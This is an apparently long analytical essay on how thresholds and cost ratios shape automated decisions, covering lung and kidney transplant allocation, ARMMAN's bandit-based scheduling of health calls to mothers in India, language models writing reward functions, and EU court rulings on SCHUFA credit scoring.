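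The Board spread the five-point reduction proportionally, but it could have divided it differently. Sinha, who wants the whole change reversed, suggests that if efficiency stays at 15 percent, all five points should come from the 20 points for children. In Sinha's view, 15 points would still put a child ahead of any adult, and patients who are hard to match would lose nothing.

### The objections

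In a letter of 24 February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, asked OPTN why it had overruled its experts and when the public would have a say. The foundation argued that departures from the list had largely resolved themselves and that the new weights would increase deaths, especially among patients who are hardest to match. Seventeen other patient organisations supported the letter.

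The campaign overstated some of its claims. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says the Board took points from categories such as height, antibodies and blood type. Those three lost 0.8 of the five points the Board took, while the two survival measures lost 2.8 and patient access lost 1.4. But a small loss can matter more to someone who already gets few offers. A representative of the transplant registry had warned the committee that short candidates, who are more often women, already had less access, and that the disadvantages of being short and having blood type O compound each other.

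Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, objected on more practical grounds that hospitals that don't want to fly far for lungs can already filter out distant offers, and that the new weight also penalises patients at hospitals willing to travel. They expect older people with scarred lungs to suffer most, because the score already gives these patients fewer points for survival after transplant.

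HRSA replied to the committee that skipping the list also hurts patients, and that about 90 percent of those waiting for an organ had been passed over at some point. This is a serious argument about fairness, but one committee member pointed out that nobody had shown whether being passed over made a patient more likely to die. The committee therefore could not weigh that harm against the deaths in the simulation.

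Monitoring is also unlikely to settle the matter quickly, although HRSA thought useful results would take only about two months. A count of 260 deaths varies by about 16 either way through chance alone, so nine extra deaths could not be distinguished from chance even over the whole period covered by the 2021 simulation. The registry's representative made a similar point, and added that patients who wait longer may be in worse condition when they reach surgery, which the death count would not show.

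### The comment round

The new weights took effect in May 2026, six months after the emergency vote. Sinha takes the delay as evidence that there was no emergency. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives the purpose as shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance. OPTN concedes that the change will not end departures from the list.

The Board's president announced the public comment period on 21 May, according to OPTN (2026). Comments closed on 3 July. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 people who had submitted a comment through its website, which offered a ready-made letter. That count is better evidence of how well the campaign was organised than of what patients would think after hearing both sides. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, also objected.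 It argued that OPTN had not produced rigorous evidence that the problem existed or that the remedy would work.

Under the emergency resolution, the new weight expires twelve months after it took effect unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it following the public comments. The weight was therefore already affecting patients when OPTN asked the public whether to keep it, whereas in 2020 and 2021 OPTN had consulted the public before the software ranked anyone.

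### Putting a price on skipping the list

The Board changed every lung patient's score to discourage procurement organisations from skipping the list. Another approach is to leave the scores unchanged and decide, organ by organ, when skipping is justified. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests rules of this kind for kidneys. Nearly 30 percent of kidneys recovered from donors go unused. Kidneys deteriorate while staff work down a list, so a hard-to-place kidney may be lost unless someone offers it out of sequence early.

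Their models estimate the probability, p, that someone among the first 100 candidates on the list will accept the kidney. Keeping a kidney in sequence when none of them will accept it costs 1. Sending it out of sequence when one of them would have accepted it costs β, because higher-ranked patients lose their turn. By the same calculation as for the bank's payments, the kidney should stay in sequence when

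p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

Most of the results use β = 0.5, which sets the threshold at a two-thirds chance of finding an early taker. A kidney therefore leaves the sequence when its risk of finding none is above one in three. If skipping the list is the action, a needless skip is a false positive and a missed hard-to-place kidney is a false negative. (Pollack and colleagues use these labels the other way round.) The threshold treats a missed kidney as twice as bad as a needless skip. If it were treated as four times as bad, the cut-off would be a risk of one in five.

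The researchers varied β and counted how many hard-to-place kidneys each model identified and how many others it needlessly diverted. More complex models generally offered better trade-offs. At a ratio of 2:1, the best of them identified 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality and needlessly diverted 1,870 of 13,612 others. A rule that used only the standard index of kidney quality identified 485 fewer and needlessly diverted 1,111 more.

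Staff could not easily check the reasons behind the best model's advice, so the team also built a system from two simpler models whose rules a clinician can read. Each rule comes with a 99 percent confidence interval for p, and a model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If neither model recommends an action, or the two conflict, the system passes the decision about the kidney to a person. In the tests, the more complex model stood in for that person. The system decided 93.5 percent of cases using the readable rules, and its average cost was 9 percent higher than the complex model's.

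The cost ratio also affects which kidneys need a person's attention. For one group of kidneys, a model's interval runs from 0.557 to 0.786. At 2:1 the threshold is two-thirds, which falls inside that interval, so the model makes no recommendation. At 1:1 the threshold would be 0.5, below the whole interval, and the model would recommend keeping those kidneys in sequence.

Pollack and colleagues estimate that their system could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. Flagging a kidney doesn't find it a recipient, however, and the study did not test where flagged kidneys should go. The predicted outcome, refusal by the first 100 candidates, is also only a proxy for discard, since many of the kidneys they refuse are transplanted later. Of the 5,170 reasonable-quality kidneys that the best model flagged, 2,079 were recorded as discarded. If saving one of those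 counts as a benefit of 2 and diverting each of the other 3,091 counts as a harm of 1, the policy does more good than harm only if offering kidneys out of sequence saves about three-quarters of those 2,079.

The team also asked an AI agent to compare the system's 113 rules with published medical research. The agent suggested reversing eight of them, each time in favour of keeping the kidney in sequence. Six of the eight rules involved donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals have often refused these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that many work well. A model trained on past refusals will classify these kidneys as hard to place even if the refusals were mistaken.

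The researchers chose the 2:1 ratio themselves. They leave it to later work to find out what clinicians and procurement staff would choose, and do not mention asking the patients who would be passed over.

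## Health calls to mothers in India: optimising under a limit on staff

In the kidney study, a kidney left the sequence whenever its risk passed a threshold, no matter how many others already had. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, could not use such a rule to decide which mothers to call, because its staff can make only a fixed number of calls each week.

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded health messages, each a minute or two long, until the child is a year old. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues report in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) that about 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and that roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also reports that about 40 percent of enrolled women did not listen past 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered.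 Health workers therefore phone some women to encourage them and sort out practical problems. From April 2022, software called SAHELI, which ARMMAN developed with researchers from Google and Harvard, chose which women they should call. It had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in 2025.

### When staffing sets the threshold

The simplest way to respect a limit on staff is to rank the cases and work down the list until the staff have no time left. Suppose the bank that screens 1,000 payments has analysts for only 100 reviews. They review the 100 payments with a fraud probability of 0.5 and leave the 200 at 0.2, so the threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.5. That implies a cost ratio between 4:1 and 1:1. The shortage of analysts led to this ratio without anyone at the bank choosing it, much as a shortage of officers lowered the ratio in Philadelphia's probation forecasts.

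If the bank keeps its real ratio and treats the staff limit separately, it can calculate how much it loses because of the limit. At 9:1, reviewing one more payment with a probability of 0.2 avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units but adds an expected loss of 0.8 units from troubling an honest customer. One more review is therefore worth 1 unit, a figure economists call a shadow price. Managers can compare it with the cost of an analyst's time.

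Ranking and stopping also assumes that everyone selected takes up the service and that nobody else asks for it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its example, a service contacts some of 100 people and can help 20. Each person asks for help with probability 0.6 if contacted and 0.1 if not, and the service picks at random among those who ask. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model ranks everyone perfectly. The last two columns follow from these figures.

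| People contacted | Expected requests | Average need of those who ask | Total need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| Top 20 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Top 30 | 25 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| Top 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Contacting 20 people fills every place, but contacting 30 meets slightly more need, because the extra requests come from people in greater need and take some places that would otherwise go to people the service never contacted. The advantage is larger when there are fewer places. With only 10, unprompted requests would fill the service and meet a total need of 5.0, while contacting the top 30 would raise that to 7.1. Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is the lower of two: the one that just fills the places, and the one that gives the highest average need among those who ask.

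In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit available from the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8 percent when each used its own best threshold. This happened because the AUC also counts performance at thresholds no hospital would use.

If nobody asks for help unprompted, the best policy is to fill the places with the highest-ranked people. ARMMAN's outgoing calls are close to that case, since its staff decide whom to phone. But in a trial described below, 1,026 of the 4,495 women selected for a call did not pick up, so a list with only as many women as staff had time to talk to would leave some of that time unused.

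### Whom would a call help?

ARMMAN's harder problem is that the woman most likely to stop listening may not be the one a call would help. A call this week can also affect how much a woman listens for months afterwards. The researchers modelled this as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a name that comes from a gambler choosing which arms to pull on a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each woman is an arm, and the bandit is restless because her behaviour can change even in weeks when nobody calls her.

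In the model, a woman's *state* each week is "engaging" if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. *Transition probabilities* give her chance of engaging next week from either state, with and without a call. The *reward* is 1 for each woman who is engaging and 0 for each who is not. The *budget* is K calls a week. The objective is to maximise the total reward over many weeks.

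An exact solution is impractical for thousands of women, since each week's calls change who is worth calling the next week. The usual shortcut, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, treats each woman separately. Suppose the planner received a subsidy for every week in which nobody calls a given woman. With no subsidy, any call that helps is worth making. Her *Whittle index* is the subsidy at which calling and not calling her become equally good. Staff call the K women with the highest indices.

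Asha and Bina, two invented women, did not listen this week. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a call helps only a woman who has stopped listening, and that later weeks count as much as early ones.

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a listener stops the following week | 25% | 20% |
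| Listening weeks gained if she restarts | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Whittle index | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The fourth row is 1 divided by the sum of the chance that a mother stops listening again and the chance that she would have come back without a call. For Asha this is 1 / (0.25 + 0.05). The index multiplies the fourth row by the improvement a call makes, which is 5 percentage points for Asha and 30 for Bina. The call should go to Bina, whose index is higher, even though Asha is more likely not to listen next week (95 percent against 70).

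How long the effect lasts also matters. If Asha had only a 2 percent chance of stopping each week after restarting, her index would rise to 0.05 / 0.07, or 0.71, and she would get the call. A rule based only on next week would still choose Bina.

An index of 0.60 means that calling Bina is worth 0.6 of a listening week. If she is the first woman below the cut-off, one more call would be worth roughly that much to ARMMAN, just as one more review was worth 1 unit to the bank. The budget determines how far down the list staff go, but it doesn't change what the charity says it values.

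ARMMAN supplied the 30-second definition and the goal of keeping women engaged, and the researchers turned them into a reward. Verma and colleagues describe the charity as an equal partner in testing the system, but do not describe mothers having a say in what it should maximise. A week of listening counts the same in the reward whether a woman is 18 or 38, and whether she hears half a message or all of it. Maximising it may also leave out women whom a call would rarely persuade, however much they need the information.

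ARMMAN had some grounds for using listening as a proxy for health, because earlier studies had linked regular listening to better knowledge and care. Listening was also easy to record, since the telephone system logs the length of each call.

### Training a predictor on its decisions

Calculating a woman's index requires her transition probabilities, but the programme has little data on women who have just enrolled. A neural network therefore predicts the probabilities from registration details, such as age, education, income, stage of pregnancy and who owns the phone. In the original *two-stage* method, the researchers trained the network to fit past behaviour, then used its predictions to compute the indices. Some of the training therefore goes towards reducing errors that would never change who gets a call.

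*Decision-focused learning* instead trains the predictor on the quality of the decisions that follow from it. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave a general measure of that quality, which they call the SPO loss:

loss(ĉ, c) = c · w\*(ĉ) − z\*(c)

The predicted costs are ĉ and the actual costs are c. The decision w\*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost, and the first term is its actual cost. The second term, z\*(c), is the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of c. The difference is regret, and *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still defines the goal of training as minimising average regret over past cases.

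Suppose two roads lead to a hospital, and one takes 20 minutes and the other 22. A model that predicts 23 and 21 minutes is off by at most 3 minutes, but an ambulance that follows it takes the slower road, for a regret of 2 minutes. If a second model predicts 40 and 60 minutes, its forecasts are too far off to be useful as travel times, but the ambulance takes the faster road and the regret is zero.

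Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same thing with 20 invented observations of two roads whose costs vary along curves. Straight lines fitted in the usual way follow the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who relied on them would often choose the wrong road. Lines trained on regret fit the data badly, but they cross where the best choice changes and make no wrong choices on those observations. Training on regret helps here because straight lines are too simple for the data. A model that predicted every cost correctly would also have no regret.

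Training on regret is difficult because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, but occasionally changes it abruptly, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a smoother quantity that is always at least as large. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) solves the equivalent problem for ARMMAN by replacing the all-or-nothing choice of the top K women with a smooth approximation during training.

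The researchers tested the method on records from an earlier ARMMAN study, with groups of 639 women and 18 calls a week for seven weeks. The two-stage network predicted behaviour slightly better than the decision-focused network. But they estimated that its 126 calls led women to listen to about 15 more messages than they would have with no calls, which was no better than calling women at random, while the decision-focused network's calls led to about 50 more.

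### The objective gets into the predictions

The two methods also chose different women. Of those the two-stage method selected, 13 percent had already given birth, compared with 2.8 percent under decision-focused learning. The reward was the same for both, and nobody at ARMMAN had decided that new mothers should get fewer calls. A health official might well have had a view on this change, but would have had to look at the list of women to discover it.

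Decision-focused training also makes the objective harder to change later. Suppose ARMMAN decides that a listening week should count double for mothers under 20. With two-stage predictions, it can keep the transition probabilities, change the reward and recompute the indices. Decision-focused training builds both the reward and the number of weekly calls into the score it maximises. Errors about women whom the old objective would never have selected don't lower that score, so they may be large. The network should therefore be retrained before anyone relies on a new reward or a much larger team of callers. Philadelphia's murder forecasts had a similar drawback, because the officials' cost ratio determined how the researchers built the model.

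An outside auditor cannot judge the choice of calls from the accuracy of the predictions alone, and would need to know the objective. In the road example, multiplying every predicted travel time by ten would leave the regret unchanged, so training on regret alone does not push the predictions to match real travel times. ARMMAN's network outputs probabilities, but its training does not reward calibration for its own sake, so the probabilities could be inaccurate even if the calls were well chosen.

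Decision-focused learning may be worth these drawbacks. Wang and colleagues found that its advantage was larger when there were fewer past records to learn from, and charities usually have few. Retraining is also a modest task for a team that still has the data and the people who built the model, but it is a serious obstacle if the modeller has left or sells the predictor as a finished product.

### What the calls achieved

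The first field study began on 26 April 2021 and ran for seven weeks with 23,003 women, divided into three groups. The first group received no calls from ARMMAN staff. In the second, staff called women in order of enrolment, and in the third, they called women selected by the two-stage bandit. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that staff made about 225 calls a week in each of the last two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to.

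Researchers counted "engagement drops", the weeks in which women who had been listening at the start no longer were, minus the weeks in which women who had not been listening at the start were. The bandit group had 32 percent fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.044). Calling women in order of enrolment reduced drops by only 5.2 percent, which could easily be chance. The choice of women therefore seems to have mattered more than the calls themselves, though the direct comparison between the two calling methods was less certain (p = 0.098).

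A later trial compared the two ways of training the network. The researchers randomly divided 9,000 women into three equal groups and had staff call 300 women a week in two of them for six weeks.

| Group | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction | Calls per listening week gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | About 3 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | About 10 |

The last column divides the 1,800 calls in each group by the drops prevented. The trial supports decision-focused learning with evidence from real calls rather than estimates from old records. But the two-stage method achieved 32 percent in the first study, so the effect varies between groups of women, and the 31 percent may not hold in other groups.

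None of this shows that anyone's health improved. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) acknowledged that ARMMAN's programmes had so far optimised and measured only listening. In a larger study, *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and randomly assigned them to a calling group or a control group. They used the decision-focused system to choose about 35 percent of the eligible women for a call, and ran the same selection on the control group, without phoning anyone, to identify similar women for comparison. ARMMAN set some of the rules: each woman could get only one call, and only women who had answered an automated message in the previous four weeks were eligible.

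Interviewers later surveyed 701 women who had taken a call and 850 controls, without knowing which group each woman was in. Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three improvements in the first two cohorts.

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight, scored as correct | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

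The evidence is weaker than the paper's claim of significant gains in health behaviour. The result for iron is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The paper reports results for 22 questions, so about one would reach that level by chance even if the calls had no effect, and only two reached it. The comparison is also biased in favour of the group that was called, because that group includes only women who picked up the service call, while the control group includes women who might not have picked up.

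The paper treats the birth-weight result as a sign of better knowledge, but the scoring counts an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kilograms or more, and 99 percent of women in both groups said they knew the weight. The question therefore seems to measure how many babies were a healthy weight. A single phone call might conceivably affect that, but a difference between the groups that the matching missed might also affect it.

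There was no significant difference in the third cohort. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened so much that a little more made no difference, partly because the messages repeat important advice. If so, an extra week of listening helps a woman who has heard few of the messages more than one who has heard most of them. The reward is 1 for every listening week in either case, so the software may send calls to women who would benefit less than others, even when it maximises listening.

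### Asking for a new objective in plain English

Health officials may also want to favour a particular group for a time, but few could write a reward function to do so. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write it. An official types a request such as "prioritise older mothers", and Google's Gemini Pro writes several reward functions as computer code. For each function, a simulator calculates whom staff would call and how the resulting listening weeks would divide between groups by age, income and education. The language model uses these results to pick the function that best fits the request, which becomes the starting point for another round.

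The researchers tested 16 requests on a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. A score of 1 meant doing as well as the reward function they wrote themselves for that request, and 0 meant doing no better than random calls. The language model averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the second round of choosing and rewriting. The ordinary reward, which treats everyone equally, averaged 0.57.

The scores measure agreement with the researchers' interpretation of each request, but a short request can be interpreted in many ways. For the request about older mothers, the researchers' function gave 0.1 for any week a woman listened and added 2 if she was in the oldest group, so her week counted 21 times as much as anyone else's. One function the language model wrote gave 1 and added 0.2, so her week counted 1.2 times as much. Both functions give priority to older women. An official who typed the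 request might have wanted either weighting, or something in between, and would have to look at the code or the simulated results to find out which one the software had used.

The language model had more trouble with vaguer requests. One asked it to help the "technically challenged", by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. Its first attempt also favoured women who were illiterate or preferred evening calls, and its revision added a condition about which organisation had enrolled them. Behari and colleagues say that people may need to clarify such requests and that health experts should monitor who benefits. They tested the method only in English and did not use the results to decide any real calls.

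### Two priorities at once

A request to favour both older and poorer women raises a further problem, because a call made to one group can't go to the other. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that the earlier system handled such conflicts unpredictably. Sometimes it heavily favoured one group, and sometimes it chose a function that was worse for both groups than another it had already written. Giving priority to women with low incomes also reduced listening among highly educated women, whom the request had not mentioned.

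In their remedy, the language model still writes about 20 candidate functions but no longer makes the final choice. Separate software scores each function against each priority and combines the scores by a rule the user selects. Suppose one function would raise listening by 20 percent among older women and 2 percent among poorer women, and another would raise it by 9 and 8 percent. A *utilitarian* rule adds the gains and favours the first function, 22 against 17. An *egalitarian* rule compares the smallest gain under each function and favours the second, 8 against 2. The *Nash* rule multiplies the gains and also favours the second, 72 against 40.

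In simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week, this approach helped the favoured groups more than the earlier system did, whichever of the three rules the user chose. The simulations used real records of how women behaved without calls but invented effects for the calls, because ARMMAN had too few past calls to estimate the real effects well.

The researchers also tried to prevent side effects. When they added a sentence to the earlier system's prompt asking it to leave other groups alone, the unwanted shifts barely shrank and the favoured groups lost their gain. When the separate software scored side effects as one more priority, the shifts were about two-thirds smaller than with the earlier system, and the favoured groups' combined gain rose from 6.8 to 15.4 percent. A visible scoring rule gives an official more control than a longer prompt, though somebody must still decide which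 rule is fair.

Later work has mostly tried to make the method cheaper or safer. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a language model to write reward functions, so that a charity could run a smaller model itself without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Another language model judged which of two functions better fitted a request. Because a request such as "prioritize older individuals" has no single right answer, the training penalises confidence where that judgement is uncertain, but this does not show how much priority the official intended. In simulation, the results matched the 2024 system at much lower running cost.

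In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) object that a newly written reward can discard an objective an organisation has spent years refining. Their system keeps the original reward and has the language model write only an addition, which the model revises after seeing the effects. In one illustration, a revision lowers the original measure from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises coverage of a favoured group from 22 to 27.5 percent. They present the system as sparing users the need to specify how to weight the two goals. But anyone who accepts that revision values a percentage point of coverage at 0.31 points or more on the original measure. Under their theory, every efficient compromise corresponds to some weight, so the system still arrives at a weight that the official may never see.

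*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists conflicting goals and strategic feedback from users among the problems that still need study. Strategic feedback could matter in a charity where several officials can type requests, because an official who wants a few more calls for a district has a reason to ask for many more.

Plain-language requests also fit poorly with decision-focused learning, the training method that did best in ARMMAN's trial. Behari and colleagues kept the transition probabilities fixed in their simulations while the reward changed. If a decision-focused network had predicted those probabilities, an official could change the objective with one sentence, but the predictions would still suit the old objective until somebody retrained the network.

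## Credit scoring in Germany: a court asks who took the decision

ARMMAN set the goal and made the calls itself, but a person refused a loan in Germany usually deals with two companies. A credit bureau gives her a score that predicts how likely she is to repay, and a bank compares the score with its threshold. If she asks why she was refused, the bureau can say that the bank decided, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the bureau reached the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing the score can itself be the decision.

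### One refusal, two companies

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, is a private company that sells banks, landlords and phone companies information on whether people pay their debts. It puts each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has. LG Bayreuth (2025), a judgment from a Bavarian regional court, explains that a score of 90 percent means she belongs to a group whose members meet 90 percent of their payment obligations.

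The case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to list the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said its business partners made the actual decisions. In 2018 she complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then sued in Wiesbaden.

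The Wiesbaden court saw that she could end up with no explanation from either company. EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but only from whoever takes it. If only the bank took a decision, SCHUFA owed her no such explanation. The bank might owe her one, but it generally did not have the information. Blasek (2025) describes the same problem in conference slides, where the applicant goes from bank to bureau and gets only general information about how scores are made.

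### Article 22 and the court's answer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The court treated the article as a ban with exceptions, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

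The court checked three conditions. First, it read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Third, it concluded that a score sent to a bank significantly affects the applicant, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The court therefore held that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract.

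The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them, leaving the applicant with the gap in protection that the Wiesbaden court had described. By treating the score as a decision, the court put the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was calculated.

### The bank's threshold

According to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA had argued that any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent decision. The argument has some force, because a score is "insufficient" only relative to a threshold, which the bank sets.

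Suppose an applicant wants to borrow €10,000 and the bureau gives her an 88 percent chance of repaying. Bank A would earn €600 if she repaid and lose €5,400 if she defaulted. Lending to a defaulter (a false negative) is therefore nine times as bad as refusing a good borrower (a false positive), and the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is 10 percent or more. Her chance is 12 percent, so Bank A would lose €120 on average by lending to her. Bank B takes her car as security and would lose only €2,400 if she defaulted. Its cost ratio is 4:1, its threshold is 20 percent, and it would expect to earn €240 by lending to her. Both banks receive the same score from the bureau, which does not need to know either bank's costs.

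The ruling also makes the bureau's legal position depend on what its customers do with the score. If Bank A always follows the score and Bank B treats it as one fact among many, the same calculation is a decision when the bureau sends it to A but may not be one when it sends it to B. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score.

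But SCHUFA knew more about lenders' purposes than its argument implied. LG Bayreuth describes how SCHUFA adjusted the base score for the client's industry and the type of deal, then reported a grade of risk. SCHUFA also chose the threshold for each grade. In a case before Nuremberg's appeal court (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), SCHUFA told three lenders on one day in July 2022 that a man was a "very critical risk", with a 1.93 or 3.92 percent probability of meeting his obligations. Even at 3.92 percent, a lender would break even only if a repaid loan earned about 24.5 times what a default cost. Hardly any lender has such an objective, so the score almost determined the result in this man's case, whereas at 88 percent the result depends on the bank.

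The court's answer is therefore more convincing about who should explain the score than about who chose the outcome. The court did not rule out that the bank had also made a decision. A refusal of credit can involve two decisions, the score and the bank's refusal, and the second may also fall under Article 22 if no person has a real part in it.

### Ten euros a month

In February 2025, the court addressed how much a credit bureau must explain, a question it had not answered in the SCHUFA case. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the bureau later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

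An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the bureau had not given CK a proper explanation, having told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, thought the bureau had already done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the court said CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she was given on each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

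In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. She was also entitled to the profile the bureau had prepared for the phone company, and to an explanation of why it differed from the favourable one.

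The bureau could not rely on trade secrecy alone to refuse an explanation. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the bureau's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law could not rule out access in all such cases. These limits also weaken a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had protected SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups as trade secrets under an older law. A German court may still protect a particular weight, but it must now balance the interests in each case.

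### Can an explanation leave out the threshold?

The CJEU gave a credit profile as an example of the "specific result" that a company must explain. CK had also been refused a contract, and that refusal needs a different explanation from the profile. Even the Austrian expert's long list did not include the phone company's threshold.

Suppose a record of an unpaid phone bill lowered the applicant's score from 91 percent to 88. The bureau can tell her that, and if she paid the bill on time, she can have the record corrected. But she still can't tell whether it changed the bank's decision. It did at Bank A, which lends above 90 percent. It made no difference at Bank B, which would lend to her at either score, or at a bank that lends only above 95 percent, which would refuse her at either score.

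| What she learns | What it lets her do |
|---|---|
| The data about her | Correct the phone bill |
| Her score, and the 3 points the bill cost her | See what lowered her score |
| Whether 91 percent would have been enough | Find out whether the bill cost her the loan |
| The 90 percent threshold | See how far short she fell, and compare banks |
| The bank's gain and loss figures | Argue that the threshold is wrong |

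The bank could give her the third item without publishing its threshold by writing, "We would have lent to you without the unpaid bill." That explanation is useful, and short enough to satisfy the court's demand for clarity. But someone has to compare 91 percent with the threshold before writing it, and a bureau that doesn't know the threshold can't do that. The two companies would have to cooperate, or the bank would have to get from the bureau the score she would have had with different data.

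The applicant needs the cost model to contest the rule itself, though not to find out what to change. Suppose Bank A also takes cars as security but still uses the loss figure for unsecured loans. Her data and score would be correct and she would be below the published threshold, but the refusal would be a mistake by the bank's own standards. To discover that, she would have to know what the bank had counted as a loss. The CJEU's judgment doesn't mention such figures, and a bank would probably call them trade secrets. A supervisory authority could check them without giving them to competitors, but the applicant would then have to rely on the authority to argue her case.

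### German courts and a simpler score

Two years after the SCHUFA ruling, applicants in Germany still had trouble using it because someone has to show that a lender drew strongly on the score. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025), Munich's appeal court took the view that a person cannot get an order to stop scoring without describing a decision that rested decisively on the score.

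The Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on explanations on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the right to details of the calculation depends on whether a company relied decisively on the score when deciding about the contract. According to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the court set aside four judgments of the Dresden appeal court, which must hear the cases again. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, notes that the ruling also addresses what claimants must set out.

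This follows from the CJEU's wording, but it brings back part of the problem the CJEU wanted to solve. The applicant has to say how much the bank relied on the score, but only the bank knows. A letter that gives her SCHUFA score as the reason for refusal would help her far more than one that cites "internal guidelines". A bank could fix this by recording in each refusal whether the score alone was below its threshold.

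It is also unclear how far German law permits the scoring. The Federal Data Protection Act sets conditions for using a score, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that these conditions authorise producing one, and the CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. If the Act does not authorise scoring, SCHUFA would have to rely on another exception in Article 22. The German government proposed a new provision on scoring in 2024, but the bill lapsed before the early election of February 2025.

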